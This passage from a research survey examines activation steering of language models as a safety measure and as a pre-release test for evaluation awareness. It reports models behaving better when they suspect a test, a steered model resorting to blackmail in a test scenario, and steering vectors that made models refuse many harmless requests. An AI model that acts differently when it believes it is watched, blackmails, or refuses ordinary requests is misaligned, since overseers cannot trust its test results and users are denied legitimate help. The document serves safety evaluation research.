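Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive, because the same cosine came with a bigger change in jailbreak success in the larger Qwen models. This conclusion may be wrong because they used the same multipliers for every model without adjusting for the length of each model's activations. Wu, Zhao and Chen showed that raw units can produce a false trend with model size.

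A lower jailbreak rate isn't always an improvement. One of the vectors that reduced jailbreak success also pushed the models towards opposing LGBTQ rights and made the Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests.

### Steering as a test before release

Some models show signs of recognising safety tests and may behave better as a result. If testers can suppress this evaluation awareness by steering the model, it should behave more as it would in ordinary use. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the tests that the outside evaluator Apollo Research ran in 2025. By February 2026, Apollo couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low deception rates of Claude Opus 4.6.

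Anthropic has used steering to investigate this before releasing models. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering Sonnet 4.5 made it less likely to mention that it was being tested and sometimes raised the rate of misaligned answers. The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere.

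Anthropic offers two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real conditions than the ordinary tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it would make the same check in real conditions. Li and colleagues' results suggest a third possibility, that the vector weakened refusal directly and evaluation awareness played little part.

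Control vectors have been less neutral than hoped, which limits how well they can distinguish these explanations. A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone. One control vector, made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary. When steered in one direction with the bookshelf vector, the model typically resorted to blackmail, while in the other direction it often said it was in a test and didn't blackmail anyone.

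The team steered every layer at once, so the shelf vector may have caused a lot of general disruption. But general disruption doesn't easily explain why steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show real changes in behaviour under testing.

Researchers can check the method on models whose behaviour they know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation. This is good evidence that the method can work, though leaving out type hints takes much less skill than deceiving someone.

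Prompting may work better than steering. In another such test model, described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a line in the system prompt stating that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the test-only behaviour, while steering vectors were less effective. The prompt might not work on a model that is less likely to treat such a statement as true.

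*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that suppressing test awareness made some models less safe and others safer. The kind of test the model thinks it is taking may also matter. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a vector that pushed Qwen3.6 27B towards the idea of an automatic grader rather than a human one made the model less aligned.

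### How a weakened model distorts the result

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it and in 5% when it suspects a test. Steering removes the suspicion completely but ruins half of the answers, and the testers count a ruined answer as good behaviour. They will measure a misbehaviour rate of 10% instead of 20%. If steering ruins three quarters of the answers, they will measure 5%, the same as without steering, and wrongly conclude that test awareness made no difference.

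A coherence check would catch this, but it can miss a subtler version. To blackmail someone, a model has to find the compromising email, see how to use it and write a convincing threat. A steered model may write fluently but appear harmless only because it fails at one of these steps. A short multiple-choice test probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because long tasks tend to suffer first. The UK team tested mathematical ability and software tool use, which are closer to what the scenario requires.

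Damage from steering can also make a model comply with harmful requests more often, because the model may get worse at recognising them. Testers may mistake this increase in compliance for previously hidden behaviour.

A better control would be a vector that reduces the model's capability as much as the real one does on tasks of similar length. If only the real vector changed the rate of misbehaviour, general damage would be unlikely to explain the change. Given the result with the shelf vector, testers would need many such controls rather than one or two.

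Testing may also get harder over time. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns that models could learn to recover from steering partway through an answer, which Llama 3.3 70B can already do to some extent. Testers would then have to steer more strongly, and capability falls faster at higher strengths.

### A safeguard that was meant to reduce capability

In June 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard that would deliberately make Claude Fable 5 less capable when users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. The methods included altered prompts, steering vectors and light fine-tuning. Users wouldn't be told, according to a system card passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

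Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours, after heavy criticism. Such requests would instead go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see the switch.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the episode shows why training targets alone can't guarantee how a model will behave. A company can train a model to be helpful and then make it less helpful while it runs. Hidden degradation is also risky because a weakened answer may still look competent, and the user may rely on it. With an open refusal or a visible switch, the user knows to look elsewhere.

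### Is the loss worth accepting?

Whether stronger control makes a model safer depends on what the steering prevents. Suppose that one request in 10,000 would lead to serious harm, and that steering prevents half of these cases but makes 5% of ordinary answers worse. Over 20,000 requests, it prevents one serious harm and makes about 1,000 answers worse. That may be a bad trade for a shopping assistant but a very good one for a model that helps run a power grid.

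Losing capability is easiest to justify in an emergency. If operators have evidence that a model is sabotaging its work, they can add a steering vector immediately, without retraining the model or relying on it to follow instructions. They might accept a large loss for a few hours, since a less capable model is also less able to carry out a plan.

One objection is that safeguards tend not to last when they visibly worsen a model's answers. Customers notice the worse answers but not the harms prevented, so operators have a constant reason to reduce the steering strength or turn steering off. A weak setting that prevents 30% of harms and always stays on would prevent more harms overall than a strong one that prevents 50% but runs only half the time.

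The emergency argument also depends on steering still working at the strengths used in an emergency, which developers have probably tested least. At those strengths, the target behaviour may have stopped increasing, or other safeguards may have weakened. Operators could instead stop the model or switch to a weaker model they have already tested, and either seems safer than steering at an untested strength.

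In everyday use, prompting, fine-tuning or a better-trained steering vector often reduces capability less than strong steering does, so a large permanent loss is hard to justify unless those methods have failed. In pre-release testing, no customer uses the steered model, but the loss still matters because it can distort the test result.

### What a safety claim should report

A claim that steering eliminated harmful answers means little without the steering strength, preferably the relative strength η, and the layers and tokens steered. Researchers who make this claim should also name the benchmarks they used to limit the strength, as in Raj's capability budgets, and report results on tests they didn't use to choose it. At least one of those tests should require long reasoning.

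Multiple-choice results aren't enough either. Luo, Liang and Xuan point out that open-ended tests need coherence checks that forced-choice tests don't. The developers should count harmful, harmless, incoherent and unfinished written answers separately. They should also repeat the safety tests with jailbreaks and with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Experimental controls also need to use the same strength as the steering they are compared with. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares each effect with the effects of random directions at the same strength, and requires it to be more than 3.5 standard deviations from zero on that scale. A control run only at low strength would make strong steering look more specific than it is, because longer random vectors also tend to have larger effects.

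A useful claim might read as follows, with invented numbers. At η = 0.2 in one middle layer, harmful answers fell from 40 to 10 out of 300, while incoherent answers rose from 2 to 5. Accuracy on GSM8K, which was not used to choose the strength, fell by 4 points. Jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time both with and without steering. Steering with each of twenty random vectors of the same length left between 36 and 43 harmful answers.
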